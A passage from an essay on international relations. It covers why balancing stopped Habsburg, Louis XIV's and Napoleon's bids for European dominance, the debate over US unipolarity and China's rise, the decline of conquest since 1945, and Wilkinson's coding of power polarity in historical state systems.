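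Philip II had silver from America but defaulted on his debts four times. After the default of 1575, his unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, and even the loyal provinces of the Netherlands joined the Dutch rebels for a while. England sent the rebels an army in 1585 and repelled Philip's Armada in 1588.

The Habsburgs had another chance in the 1620s, when Emperor Ferdinand II defeated rebels in Bohemia and then the king of Denmark. *The 500 year war*, Prospect's review of Brendan Simms's history of Europe, cites Simms's view that Germany was the permanent arena of these struggles because of its economic and military potential. Protestant Sweden invaded Germany in 1630 and soon received subsidies from Catholic France, which entered the war openly in 1635. Catalonia and Portugal rebelled against Spain in 1640. The emperor made peace at Westphalia in 1648, and Spain made peace with France in 1659.

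### Louis XIV

France was now the strongest state, with about 20 million people and, by the 1690s, an army of more than 300,000. When Louis XIV invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667, England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic allied within months to limit his gains. He broke up their alliance almost as quickly by paying Charles II of England to join him in attacking the Dutch and paying Sweden to change sides. He also got Emperor Leopold to promise neutrality.

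In 1672 the Dutch had little help against the armies of France, England and two German bishops. They flooded their land to halt the French. Emperor Leopold and Spain then came to their aid, and Charles II of England left the war in 1674 because Parliament would not pay for it. But a decade later Leopold accepted new French gains along the Rhine so that he could fight the Ottomans, who had besieged Vienna in 1683.

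England became a steady opponent of Louis XIV of France only after 1688, when the Dutch leader William of Orange took the English throne. It fought Louis alongside the Dutch, Austria and Spain until 1697. Another war began in 1701, after Louis's grandson inherited Spain and its empire. This time Spain and Bavaria fought alongside France, while Portugal and Savoy left Louis in 1703 to join England, Austria, Prussia and the Dutch.

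In 1711 the emperor died, and his brother Charles, the coalition's candidate for the Spanish throne, became ruler of Austria. A complete victory for the coalition would now have come close to restoring Charles V's empire, so Britain had less reason to go on fighting. Its new government also wanted to end an expensive and unpopular war. In the peace of 1713–14 Louis's grandson kept Spain but renounced the French throne, and Austria received the southern Netherlands and most of Spain's land in Italy.

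In *Napoleonic Empire*, Watson describes the settlements of Westphalia and Utrecht (1713) as directed against hegemony, Utrecht explicitly so. But he thinks the pull towards hegemony persisted because a degree of authority in the system also benefited the weaker states.

### Napoleon

Napoleon went further than either predecessor. By 1811 he governed about 44 million people directly, from Rome to Hamburg, and members of his family ruled Naples, Westphalia and, in name, Spain. He had absorbed the Netherlands, Genoa and Tuscany, and he controlled the foreign policy of most of Germany.

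Britain was the only great power that belonged to every coalition against France, as *By Land or by Sea* (2025) notes. Its navy protected it from invasion, so it could do without the huge army that continental states needed and concentrate on trade. After losing his fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, Napoleon tried to ruin Britain by closing Europe's ports to its goods. British goods came in through any coast he did not control, which was a major reason he invaded Portugal in 1807, annexed the Dutch and the German North Sea coast in 1810, and attacked Russia in 1812 after the tsar opened his ports to neutral ships.

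Napoleon raised about 600,000 men against Russia, and according to Hui, allies provided half of them. Most of the army did not return. Prussia changed sides in March 1813, Austria in August and Bavaria in October. At Chaumont in March 1814, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace, and Britain added a subsidy of £5 million. Paris fell later that month.

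### Mercenaries, loans and sold offices

Hui argues that early modern rulers wanted to dominate Europe but chose what she calls "self-weakening expedients" over self-strengthening reforms such as Qin's. Kings turned to people who already had soldiers or money instead of conscripting and taxing their subjects through their own officials.

Kings hired military contractors, who brought mercenaries. Contractors expected monthly payment, but taxes came in slowly over the year, and unpaid troops mutinied or changed sides. Charles V's unpaid army sacked Rome in 1527. Kings borrowed to cover these bills. Lenders who doubted that a king would repay them demanded control of future taxes, including the right to collect them. Kings also sold public offices, and the buyers kept part of the revenue.

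Qin's conquests made its next war easier to pay for, but a king who borrows for each campaign may find the next one harder to pay for, even if he wins every battle. If his yearly income is 100 and he borrows 100 for each campaign at 10 per cent interest, interest takes half his income after five campaigns. According to Hui, France and the Habsburgs balanced each other's weaknesses more than their strengths.

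France might have avoided relying on mercenaries and the sale of offices. In 1445 Charles VII created Europe's first standing army, twenty companies of heavy cavalry, and raised taxes sharply. But he continued both practices, keeping mercenaries in the infantry, and his successors found it easier to extend them than to reform the administration. The practices became hard to abandon because a king first had to repay lenders and compensate officeholders.

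The argument fits the Habsburgs very well. Philip II's troops mutinied and he defaulted on his debts, as one would expect from it, and this did him as much harm as any hostile alliance. The argument fits Louis XIV less well. He sold offices and borrowed heavily, but he had a large army under royal control, and France kept Strasbourg and Franche-Comté after he took them. His neighbours had to field armies as large as his own for most of 25 years to hold him back.

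The French Revolution abolished the sold offices and introduced conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit. In Hui's view, Napoleon was close to putting Europe on China's path to unification in 1810. She gives several reasons why he failed. France had to invent its reforms in a few years, while Qin could copy methods that others had tested for centuries. These reforms alarmed other rulers, who could see that France had become a different kind of state. Napoleon also depended on allies, so he was vulnerable when they left. Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies after he beat them, and Spanish soldiers from broken units became guerrillas.

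Qin reportedly killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers. Hui observes that Europeans did not do this to each other, partly because a conqueror might need the losers as allies, but that they used such methods against peoples they considered uncivilised. Napoleon's record fits this distinction. In 1799 he ordered the killing of more than 2,000 Ottoman prisoners at Jaffa, in Palestine. When he captured an Austrian army at Ulm six years later, he let the officers go home on parole and sent the ordinary soldiers to France as prisoners of war.

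Hui also thinks most European states had too little administration for a conqueror to take over. Napoleon's experience partly supports this. He drew money and recruits from the well-governed Netherlands and northern Italy, but in Spain local committees continued the war even though his brother held the capital.

Loans did not weaken Britain. From the 1690s it borrowed from a broad public, with Parliament's taxes as security, so it could spend far more in wartime than it collected. It paid its allies about £66 million between 1793 and 1815. Hui counts this credit system as a self-strengthening reform that Qin never had. Levy and Christiaan Bedrij-Arpa argue, in Levy's *Research Summary* (2022), that British fear of a similar financial revolution in France helped cause the wars that began in 1792.

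### Powers from the edge

In *The Precarious Balance*, first published in German in 1948, Ludwig Dehio argued that powers from the edge of the system saved Europe's balance, often with strength drawn from lands or trade outside Europe. The Ottomans distracted Charles V, and the English and Dutch fought Philip II with ships and the profits of trade. The same two sea powers later led the resistance to Louis XIV, and Britain and Russia wore Napoleon down.

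The theory explains Napoleon's failure best. By 1810 he had beaten every great power on the continent, and it is hard to see who could have stopped him if the Channel had not protected Britain and Russia had not been so large. The theory explains much less of the Habsburgs' failure, because their most persistent enemy, France, was at the centre of the system.

Dehio's marginal powers also helped the leading state at times. Charles II of England joined Louis XIV's attack on the Dutch, and Tsar Alexander I was Napoleon's ally from 1807 and used the alliance to take Finland from Sweden. Russia fought Napoleon through to his defeat only after he invaded it. According to Robert Wilson, a British officer at Russian headquarters, the Russian commander Kutuzov did not want to destroy Napoleon in 1812 because he thought the benefit would go to Britain.

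Outside help was also dangerous. The Greeks who asked for Rome's help in 201 BCE got rid of two kings but eventually lost their own independence. In 1814 Russian troops were in Paris, and the following January Britain, Austria and France signed a secret treaty against Russian and Prussian demands in Poland and Saxony. Russia settled for most of Napoleon's Polish client state. Unlike the Greek world, Europe had two strong outsiders, Britain and Russia, and neither wanted the other to dominate.

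Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, explains why an island power enters continental wars only when it must. Continental states can rarely afford a great navy because they need armies against one another. The island is therefore safe unless they form a strong alliance, which it tries to prevent by promising support and threatening enmity. It fights only if this fails. Britain's conduct after 1688 broadly fits this account, but Charles II had earlier done the opposite by helping Louis XIV against the Dutch.

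### Nobles, towns, bishops and mountains

Jørgen Møller argued in a 2014 article that the explanation lies inside European states and goes back to the Middle Ages. Nobles, towns and clergy had rights that a king could not easily override, and their assemblies could refuse taxes. A ruler who needed their consent could not mobilise a whole society for conquest. Møller's account helps explain Hui's, because kings sold offices and borrowed partly to get round these assemblies.

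Charles V met resistance to taxation across his lands. In 1520 the towns of Castile rebelled, partly over taxes for his imperial election, and in 1539 his birthplace, Ghent, refused to pay for his war with France. Castile later paid far more than his other kingdoms because he had broken its towns' resistance. The Catalans rebelled in 1640 after years of pressure to provide more troops and money. France came closest to conquering Europe after it had abolished the privileges of its nobles, clergy and towns, which is consistent with Møller's argument.

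But strong assemblies could also make a state more powerful. Parliament's control over taxes was one reason lenders trusted the British government. In Poland, by contrast, a single member could break up the assembly. Poland could neither threaten its neighbours nor defend itself, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Internal checks may have prevented a universal empire, but they did not protect every state that had them.

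Prussia and Russia had by then reformed their armies and administrations, as Hui notes, and used their new strength to expand. The Scholar's Stage, a history blog, suggests that war did more to eliminate weak governments than to create strong ones. Poland's disappearance is consistent with this.

*Why Europe* traces the division of power to the eleventh century, when the Catholic Church and Europe's lay rulers fought over how much authority each had. In 1076 Pope Gregory VII declared Emperor Henry IV deposed, and German princes used the quarrel to win more freedom from the emperor. A later conqueror of Europe would have had to deal with a Church that no king controlled. In 1526 the pope joined an alliance against Charles V, but Napoleon later annexed Rome and imprisoned the pope.

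Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) traces Europe's division to the kingdoms that replaced the western Roman empire. They let its tax system decay and paid their warriors with land, which left kings poor and nobles strong. Scheidel argues that geography made the division last. Western Europe has large peninsulas and islands, several mountain chains and no single river basin rich enough to dominate the others. It is also far from the steppe, whose mounted armies repeatedly pushed Chinese rulers to build large states.

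These causes explain well why nobody came close to ruling Europe before 1500. They are less useful for comparing the later bids, because the mountains were the same for Charles V, Louis XIV and Napoleon. Napoleon crossed the Alps with an army in 1800. The Channel stopped him only because Britain had the stronger navy. William of Orange's successful landing in 1688 shows that the Channel alone could not prevent an invasion.

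### Did most states balance?

Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, argued in 1994 that theorists had misread this history. Threatened states often hid by declaring neutrality or hoping the danger would pass. Others tried to "transcend" the problem through agreements and shared rules. He thought more states joined the stronger side than balanced against it, and some of his best evidence comes from the Napoleonic period.

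| | At war with France | Allied with France |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 1793–1802, 1803–14, 1815 | Never |
| **Austria** | 1792–97, 1799–1801, 1805, 1809, 1813–14, 1815 | 1812 |
| **Russia** | 1798–1800, 1805–07, 1812–14, 1815 | From 1807, with growing distrust |
| **Prussia** | 1792–95, 1806–07, 1813–14, 1815 | 1806, 1812 |
| **Spain** | 1793–95, 1808–14 | 1796–1808, with a short peace |

Every major opponent of France except Britain was its ally at some point, though for different reasons. Austria and Prussia joined Napoleon in 1812 after crushing defeats, and Austria secretly assured Russia that it would do as little as possible. Russia, which allied with him in 1807, and Prussia, which did so early in 1806, acted more from greed. Napoleon gave Prussia Hanover, the British king's German territory. In the summer of 1806 Prussia learned that he had offered to return it to Britain, and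 by October Prussia and France were at war.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that states often side with a rising power to share its gains, not only out of fear. Each state that joins makes the leader stronger, which makes joining more tempting for the next one. This helped Napoleon until 1812 and then worked against him, because the German princes wanted to be on the winning side again.

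Frendem offers a less cynical reason for siding with a possible hegemon. A state that opposes the hegemon has fewer troops left to face its neighbours, which may then ally with the hegemon against it. Siding with the hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but makes it more likely that the hegemon will dominate. A state should compare the two risks and mix the strategies when both are high. Emperor Leopold's truce with Louis XIV in 1684 fits this reasoning, since the Ottomans were then the more urgent danger. Frendem reports that European cases between 1683 and 1913 support the argument well.

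Kruger argues in *Myths of the European State System* that rulers sometimes sought and achieved a balance of power but rarely put it ahead of their other concerns. Religion, dynastic claims and the wish for a particular province appear in almost every alliance of the period. These mixed motives do not refute Waltz, who never said that states must want a balance. It is more damaging to his theory that so many states actively helped the strongest power.

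The political scientist John Vasquez concludes that overexpansion, not balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so the invasion of Russia was not simply a blunder. She concedes that critics have found balancing against France weak, but considers it much stronger than balancing against Qin because Britain never gave up for long. Other states formed seven coalitions against France in 23 years, while Qin's attacks, by her count, met with eight allied responses in 135 years.

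Napoleon remained in power after the retreat from Moscow. He raised a new army and won two battles in Germany in May 1813, but lost the campaign in the autumn, after Austria had joined Russia and Prussia. His overexpansion had made this final coalition possible, and the coalition ended his rule.

### Five centuries of alliances

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested balancing more systematically. They measured how military power was distributed among the great powers from 1495 to the end of the twentieth century, using army size for the European system and naval strength for the global one. Then they checked whether the other great powers allied against the leading state.

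Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarize earlier findings that great powers systematically balanced against land powers close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. Their 2005 paper put the dividing line at about a third of the system's military capabilities. This makes sense given the free-rider problem, since a coalition takes substantial resources and a state only slightly ahead may not justify them.

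In the 2010 paper, Levy and Thompson report that balancing was much less frequent in the global maritime system than on land, and that greater concentrations of power at sea led to fewer and smaller coalitions. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. One exception was the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain.

Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. The British navy could blockade France but could not occupy it. But the British East India Company had conquered much of the Indian subcontinent by 1815. Levy and Thompson's tests cover only great powers, so they provide little evidence about the danger a sea power poses to weaker states overseas.

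The results on land are more compatible with Schroeder than they seem. If two great powers form a coalition against the leader while two others stay neutral and a fifth helps it, someone counting coalitions will find balancing, even though most of the individual states did something else. For example, Prussia stayed out of the coalition of 1805, and Spain fought on Napoleon's side, losing much of its fleet at Trafalgar.

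Part of the link between a strong leading state and an alliance against it may also exist because the alliance led that state to raise more troops. Louis XIV's army reached its greatest size in the 1690s, when he was already fighting a large coalition. The order of events in 1667 and 1701 still supports Levy and Thompson, because Louis's gains came first in both cases.

### Europe and the general law

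Even in Europe, the record supports balance-of-power theory only in a qualified form. Napoleon controlled the foreign policy of most of the continent from 1807 to 1812, so a hegemony did form, though briefly. Levy and Thompson's 2010 version of the theory predicts that there will be no "sustained" hegemonies. That fits the record, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the other powers stop a hegemony before it forms.

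Three failed bids are also a small sample. If each had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would fail about 30 per cent of the time. The bids were not independent either, because France and Austria took part in all of them and rulers learned from earlier wars. By 1814 the allies had seen their coalitions break up for twenty years, so they banned separate peaces in the Treaty of Chaumont.

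Levy regards the difference between Europe and other continental systems, including Warring States China, as a puzzle, and in 2022 he and Thompson were working on a book that would address it. European history alone can't explain the difference, because the proposed causes were nearly always present together. For example, when Napoleon fell, Britain had a navy and credit, Russia had great distances, and the old monarchy's debts still strained the French treasury. Hui's judgement that the outcome was contingent seems right for Napoleon, who needed only a few more years of Russian and Austrian cooperation to consolidate what he had, but it is harder to accept for Philip II, who could not reliably pay his army in the Netherlands.

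## The United States after 1991, a leading power that neither was balanced nor absorbed others

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States became the only great power. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, report that its economy was larger relative to its rivals' than that of any leading state in modern history, except the United States itself just after the Second World War. In 2006 it accounted for 46 per cent of the world's military spending. If concentrated power provokes balancing, as Waltz argued, other states should have balanced heavily against the United States after 1991.

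Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) distinguishes unipolarity from hegemony. The United States was not a hegemon in the sense of controlling the foreign policy of every other state. It came closest to such control among its allies. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) quotes a European diplomat who could accept American leadership but not leadership by another European state. The Greeks who turned to Rome in 201 BCE also preferred a distant power to one next door.

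### Waltz's forecast and Wohlforth's reply

Waltz's 1993 article, *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, predicted that other powers, "alone or in concert", would bring American power into balance. Waltz thought Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China might become great powers within ten to twenty years. In 2000 he called unipolarity the least durable arrangement because a dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and wears itself out, and because weaker states worry about its future conduct even if it shows restraint. He conceded that the theory could not predict when a new balance would form. Balances had formed easily after earlier great wars because several great powers remained, but only one remained after the Cold War.

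Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, replied that unipolarity could last, and that the main danger to it was an American withdrawal from world affairs. The United States was so far ahead that weaker states would lose more than they gained by opposing it, and so had reason to side with it. Its potential rivals were also close together in Europe and Asia, so any of them that armed heavily would alarm its neighbours first. Even together, China, Russia, France and Germany spent about $174 billion on their armed forces in 2006, a third of what the United States spent, according to Ikenberry and his co-authors.

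T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), doubts that cost explains so much. A rough balance is enough between nuclear-armed states, and Paul sees no reason why China and Russia could not have provided one together. He thinks they held back because they did not expect the United States to take their land or end their independence. This is plausible, but it departs from Waltz, who argues that good behaviour offers little reassurance because it may not last.

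Scholars agree that military balancing was scarce. Ikenberry, in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (2001), wrote that American power had grown in the decade after the Soviet collapse and that geopolitical balancers were "not to be found". According to Paul, neither NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe nor American plans for missile defence had provoked a major response by 2005. Layne, who expected unipolarity to end, admitted in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that no new great power had yet emerged to restore the balance.

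The twenty years Waltz had allowed for his forecast ended in 2013. Germany and Japan were still American allies and had no nuclear weapons, although he had called it "a structural anomaly" for a country to choose not to become a great power. He correctly expected China to rise "even without trying very hard", but predicting that a fast-growing country of more than a billion people will become powerful requires little balance-of-power theory.

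### Soft balancing

Some scholars answered that states were balancing by other means. Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) describes actions that delay, frustrate or undermine the leading state's policies without directly challenging its military strength. For example, a government can refuse the use of its territory or tie the leader up in international institutions. T. V. Paul uses the term for limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, whose members imply that they may form real alliances if the United States goes too far. He examines the Kosovo war of 1999 and the lead-up to the Iraq war in 2002–03.

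In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without the approval of the UN Security Council because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution. Before the Iraq war, France, Germany and Russia worked together to deny the United States a Council resolution authorising it. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament failed to approve letting American troops through, which ruled out a planned invasion from the north. The United States invaded from the south less than three weeks later. The opposition made both wars more awkward to fight but did not prevent either.

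Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) that this relabels ordinary diplomatic friction. Governments that feared American domination would have raised their military spending or sought allies, and those that opposed the Iraq war mostly did neither. Germany let American forces use its airspace and their bases there throughout the invasion. Allies had also quarrelled with Washington during the Cold War. France withdrew its forces from NATO's military command in 1966 without trying to balance American power. In the same issue of *International Security*, Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth offered simpler explanations for the supposed cases, such as that Russia sold weapons to China because its arms factories needed customers.

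The objection is persuasive because most of these governments opposed a particular war and were not trying to check American dominance. Pape did make one testable claim, that soft balancing might lead to military balancing, but France instead rejoined NATO's military command in 2009.

Layne proposed another category, "leash-slipping", in which states build up their strength to act without American permission, though they do not fear an American attack. Europe's plans for its own defence forces fit this description. But leash-slipping is hard to tell from an ally's wish for more influence until a state has built enough strength to constrain the leading power.

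### Does China's rise count?

The main dispute is now about China. The table compares the Chinese and American shares of world totals. The 2006 figures are from Ikenberry and colleagues, and the 2024 figures are rounded estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Share of world total | United States, 2006 | China, 2006 | United States, 2024 | China, 2024 |
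|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output at market exchange rates** | 28% | 6% | 26% | 17% |
| **Output adjusted for local prices** | 23% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| **Military spending** | 46% | 4% | 37% | 12% |

China is already ahead on the second measure, although part of that change comes from revised price surveys. On the third, the United States spent about eleven times as much as China in 2006 and three times as much in 2024. Comparing spending in dollars understates China's forces, because its soldiers and shipyard workers earn less, but annual spending also leaves out decades of earlier American investment in bases, submarines and aircraft.

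*The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) argues that the world is still unipolar because China trails too far in technology to be an equal and other states have neither formed alliances nor armed themselves in ways that constrain the United States. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply on the Cato Institute's website, points out that great powers have rarely been equals. Austria-Hungary was backward in 1914, and the Soviet Union never matched American technology, but scholars count both as poles. In Shifrinson's view, a state needs only enough "good enough" equipment to affect the decisions of the others. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* also treats the unipolar period as over.

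Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Monteiro looks at the ability to send large forces to distant regions, which only the United States has. The American lead is much smaller in a war over Taiwan, which would take place within range of China's land-based missiles. Local strength matters more for balancing, because a state can check a leading power in its own region without being able to fight near that power's territory.

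China's military build-up is probably internal balancing, at least in part. China has bought missiles that can hit aircraft carriers and now has more warships than the United States, though smaller ones on average. Its leaders openly oppose American hegemony. But they also want Taiwan, and would need much of the same equipment to take it even if the United States were no stronger than France.

China's ties with Russia are weaker evidence. The two governments announced a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They hold joint exercises, and China has helped Russia keep fighting by buying its oil and selling it machinery and electronics. But neither has promised to defend the other, let alone made the kind of pledges Napoleon's enemies made at Chaumont, so their cooperation against the United States does not amount to a balancing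 coalition.

Japan, Australia and India have moved closer to Washington because they fear China. Shifrinson takes American efforts to recruit them as a sign that unipolarity is over. By the rule Kaufman and colleagues apply to Bavaria's alliance with Napoleon, these states are bandwagoning if only the United States could dominate the system, and balancing if China could. Other states' slow response to American power fits Levy and Thompson's finding that fewer coalitions form against leading sea powers than against leading land powers.

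### State death since 1816

By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989. It overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but annexed neither country, although a leading power that nobody balanced might have been expected to expand.

American restraint was part of a much wider change. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Her definition covers occupied countries that keep their borders as well as absorbed ones, and she counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths.

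Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared on average every three years between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of the states of that period died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now, so the same risk today would end one state a year. Fazal (2004) finds in *State Death in the International System* that violent state deaths almost ceased after 1945. The clearest later case of a recognised state being absorbed by force is South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

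States caught between two rivals were the most likely to die, as Poland did in 1795, because each rival fears that the other will seize the state between them. Fazal finds only a weak link between a state's own power and its survival, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which survival depends on strength.

The number of state deaths depends on what counts as a state. Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* includes groups that govern territory without diplomatic recognition, which adds a great many state deaths. Two examples are East Timor, which Indonesia invaded nine days after the territory declared independence in 1975, and Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run breakaway region that Azerbaijan retook in 2023. Conquest after 1945 was therefore more common than Fazal's series suggests, but most of its victims had few or no embassies.

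Russia's war on Ukraine is the most serious exception. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, tried to take Kyiv in 2022, and that September claimed four more regions, none of which it fully controlled. In 2025 it held about a fifth of the country. Fazal describes the invasion as the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer a recognised state outright. If Russia keeps what it has taken, Ukraine will have lost territory but survived as a state. If Russia had installed an obedient government in Kyiv and left the borders unchanged, the result would have resembled hegemony more than absorption.

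### Nuclear retaliation

Waltz noted in 2000 that China had only five to seven missiles able to hit almost any American target, and about a dozen more that could reach the west coast. The missiles were slow to fuel and were in fixed positions, so an American first strike might well have destroyed them. But a president would have had to be sure of destroying them all, because no conquest would have been worth the risk that a few surviving missiles could destroy Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego.

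Monteiro uses this test to separate the states that can deter even the leading power (China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) from most others, which cannot. Nuclear weapons thus help to explain why the United States neither absorbed other states nor was balanced after 1991. They protect their owners from absorption and, as Paul observes, make it less urgent for them to seek allies. A state that can defend itself alone has less need of the kind of coalition that Olson thought hard to organise.

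A nuclear arsenal protects a state only as long as enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States might be able to destroy Russia's entire arsenal in a surprise attack. Russia has since modernised its forces, and by 2025 China had about 600 warheads, some on submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles, better defences and perhaps advanced AI could make retaliation uncertain again.

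Most states, including Iraq, have no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not annex Iraq. Nuclear weapons can also protect an invader. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders. When Russia invaded, other governments sent weapons but not troops, partly because they feared a nuclear war.

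### Ruling people who resist

In late 2007 the United States had about 170,000 soldiers in Iraq, or six for every thousand Iraqis, and was still struggling to control the country. At the same ratio, occupying a country of 200 million people would take 1.2 million soldiers, nearly all of the American active-duty force. The Afghan government, which the United States had supported for twenty years, collapsed in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

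Nationalism makes conquest harder because people may go on resisting after their army has lost. About half of the states that have lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether they do. Invaders often misjudge this resistance. Russia expected Ukraine to fall as quickly as Crimea had in 2014, but many Crimeans had felt closer to Moscow than to Kyiv.

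How well nationalism protects a country from conquest depends on what the conqueror is prepared to do. Deportation helped Assyria hold its provinces, and Soviet deportations and arrests had largely broken armed resistance in the Baltic states by the early 1950s. American commanders in Iraq had to answer to voters, courts and the press. A government without those restraints, or one that could police a hostile population with far fewer people, would find direct rule easier.

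### The norm against conquest

Fazal attributes the fall in state death to a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour. Governments wrote a ban on taking territory by force into the UN Charter in 1945, and the Organization of African Unity and other regional bodies adopted similar rules. The United States had its own reasons to enforce the ban, since it had no further territorial ambitions and saw wars over land as a threat to stability. In 1978 Vietnam overthrew the government of Cambodia and installed another but claimed hardly any land, which suggests that the rule had some effect.

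The norm's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1945. Fazal herself mentions nuclear weapons, the division of the world between two superpowers, and trade. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) note on Lemke's book, death rates after 1945 also seem to have fallen more for unrecognised groups than for sovereign states. If the norm were the main cause, recognised states should have benefited most, since they are the ones it covers.

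The norm is also a poor safeguard against the strongest state, because that state has been its chief enforcer. Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), warned that conquest could return if American power or preferences changed. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland or the Panama Canal, and talked of making Canada an American state. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, argue that such threats erode a prohibition on conquest that dates to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes the norm as a pillar of the international order that is "now crumbling", and fears that other states will be tempted to seize territory if Russia gains recognition for its conquests.

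### Does conquest still pay?

Gilpin's view that conquest was profitable applied to farming societies. Brooks argued in a 1999 article that conquering the most advanced economies is no longer profitable. Companies spread production across many countries and depend on foreign suppliers and skilled staff, so an invader might capture a factory without the inputs that make it work. Taiwan's chip plants today, for example, rely on Dutch machines, foreign software, and engineers who could leave or refuse to cooperate.

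Peter Liberman had reached a different conclusion in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), a study of occupied industrial societies. Nazi Germany extracted large sums from Western Europe, and economic historians estimate that France's payments exceeded a third of its national output in several years of the occupation. Most workers in the occupied countries kept working because they needed their wages. Liberman thought modern economies could even be easier to exploit, because they produce more than people need to survive and already have tax offices, railways and police that an occupier can use.

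Liberman and Brooks can both be right about different economies. Liberman's strongest cases come from the age of coal, steel and assembly lines, and depend on an occupier willing to be ruthless. Brooks's argument covers industries that rely on knowledge and foreign supplies, and would be weaker if a conqueror could run the captured plants with its own staff and machines. It hardly applies to countries whose wealth lies in oil, minerals or farmland, as Kuwait's did in 1990, so conquering them could still be profitable.

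Rulers do not always expect to profit from conquest. Vladimir Putin said in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state", and in 2022 he accepted heavy sanctions and the loss of most of Russia's gas market in Europe to try to conquer it.

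## How often balancing has failed across world history

Balancing failed against Assyria, Qin and Rome, but three famous examples are not enough to establish how often it fails. To find out, David Wilkinson classified whole state systems at regular dates over several thousand years, and a group led by William Wohlforth, Richard Little and Stuart Kaufman compared eight detailed case studies. Both studied how power was distributed rather than counting alliances as Levy and Thompson did for Europe, and both rejected the idea that balance is the normal condition of state systems.

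### Wilkinson's scale

Wilkinson counts a network of war and diplomacy as a system if it has at least one city of 10,000 people and does not belong to a larger network. His *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (1999) lists eighteen systems that certainly or probably qualify, including medieval Ireland and the towns of the Mississippi valley. At its greatest extent, his East Asian system included Korea, Mongolia, Tibet, Vietnam, Burma and Thailand as well as China.

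He then uses a system's political history to place it on a seven-value scale. The table shows the scale and the number of dates at which East Asia had each value, before and after Qin unified China in 221 BCE.

| Value | Meaning | 1025–225 BCE | 200 BCE–1850 CE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal empire** | One centralised state governs nearly the whole system | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| **Hegemony** | One great power oversees states that keep their own governments | 9 | 2 | 11 |
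| **Unipolarity** | One great power, which many others resist or ignore | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| **Bipolarity** | Two great powers | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tripolarity** | Three great powers | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **Multipolarity** | More than three great powers | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| **Nonpolarity** | Many small states and no great power | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All dates** | | 33 | 83 | 116 |

Hegemony and unipolarity are the hardest categories to tell apart. To code a system as hegemonic, Wilkinson looks for tribute, flattery or obedience from other states, especially former great powers, because a king's boast of supremacy is not enough. If the other states behave as they did before, he codes the system as unipolar. He rules out universal empire whenever most of the system's territory and population lies outside the control of a single centralised state.

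Each coding describes a single year. Wilkinson began with one date per century for East Asia, then moved to one every 50 years and finally to one every 25. He used one date every ten years for the Near East.

If a state is missing from the records for a short time, Wilkinson usually assumes that it was busy with domestic affairs. If the gap lasts for centuries, he assumes that the state had collapsed and stops counting it as a great power. This is reasonable, but it means he can miss a great power whose records were lost.

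### The results for five systems

In East Asia, one power dominated at 57 of the 116 dates, counting universal empire, hegemony and unipolarity together. The system was balanced, with two or more great powers, at another 57. It was balanced at all eighteen dates from 725 to 300 BCE, which supports Hui's view that Waltz was right about the early part of this history. After Qin's unification, one power dominated slightly more often than not.

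Wilkinson found that the Near Eastern system from 1500 to 700 BCE was mostly multipolar or unipolar and never a universal empire, though Egypt came close. Of the nineteen dates he examined between 900 and 720 BCE, the system was multipolar at ten, tripolar at one and unipolar at eight. Assyria was the single great power at all eight unipolar dates.

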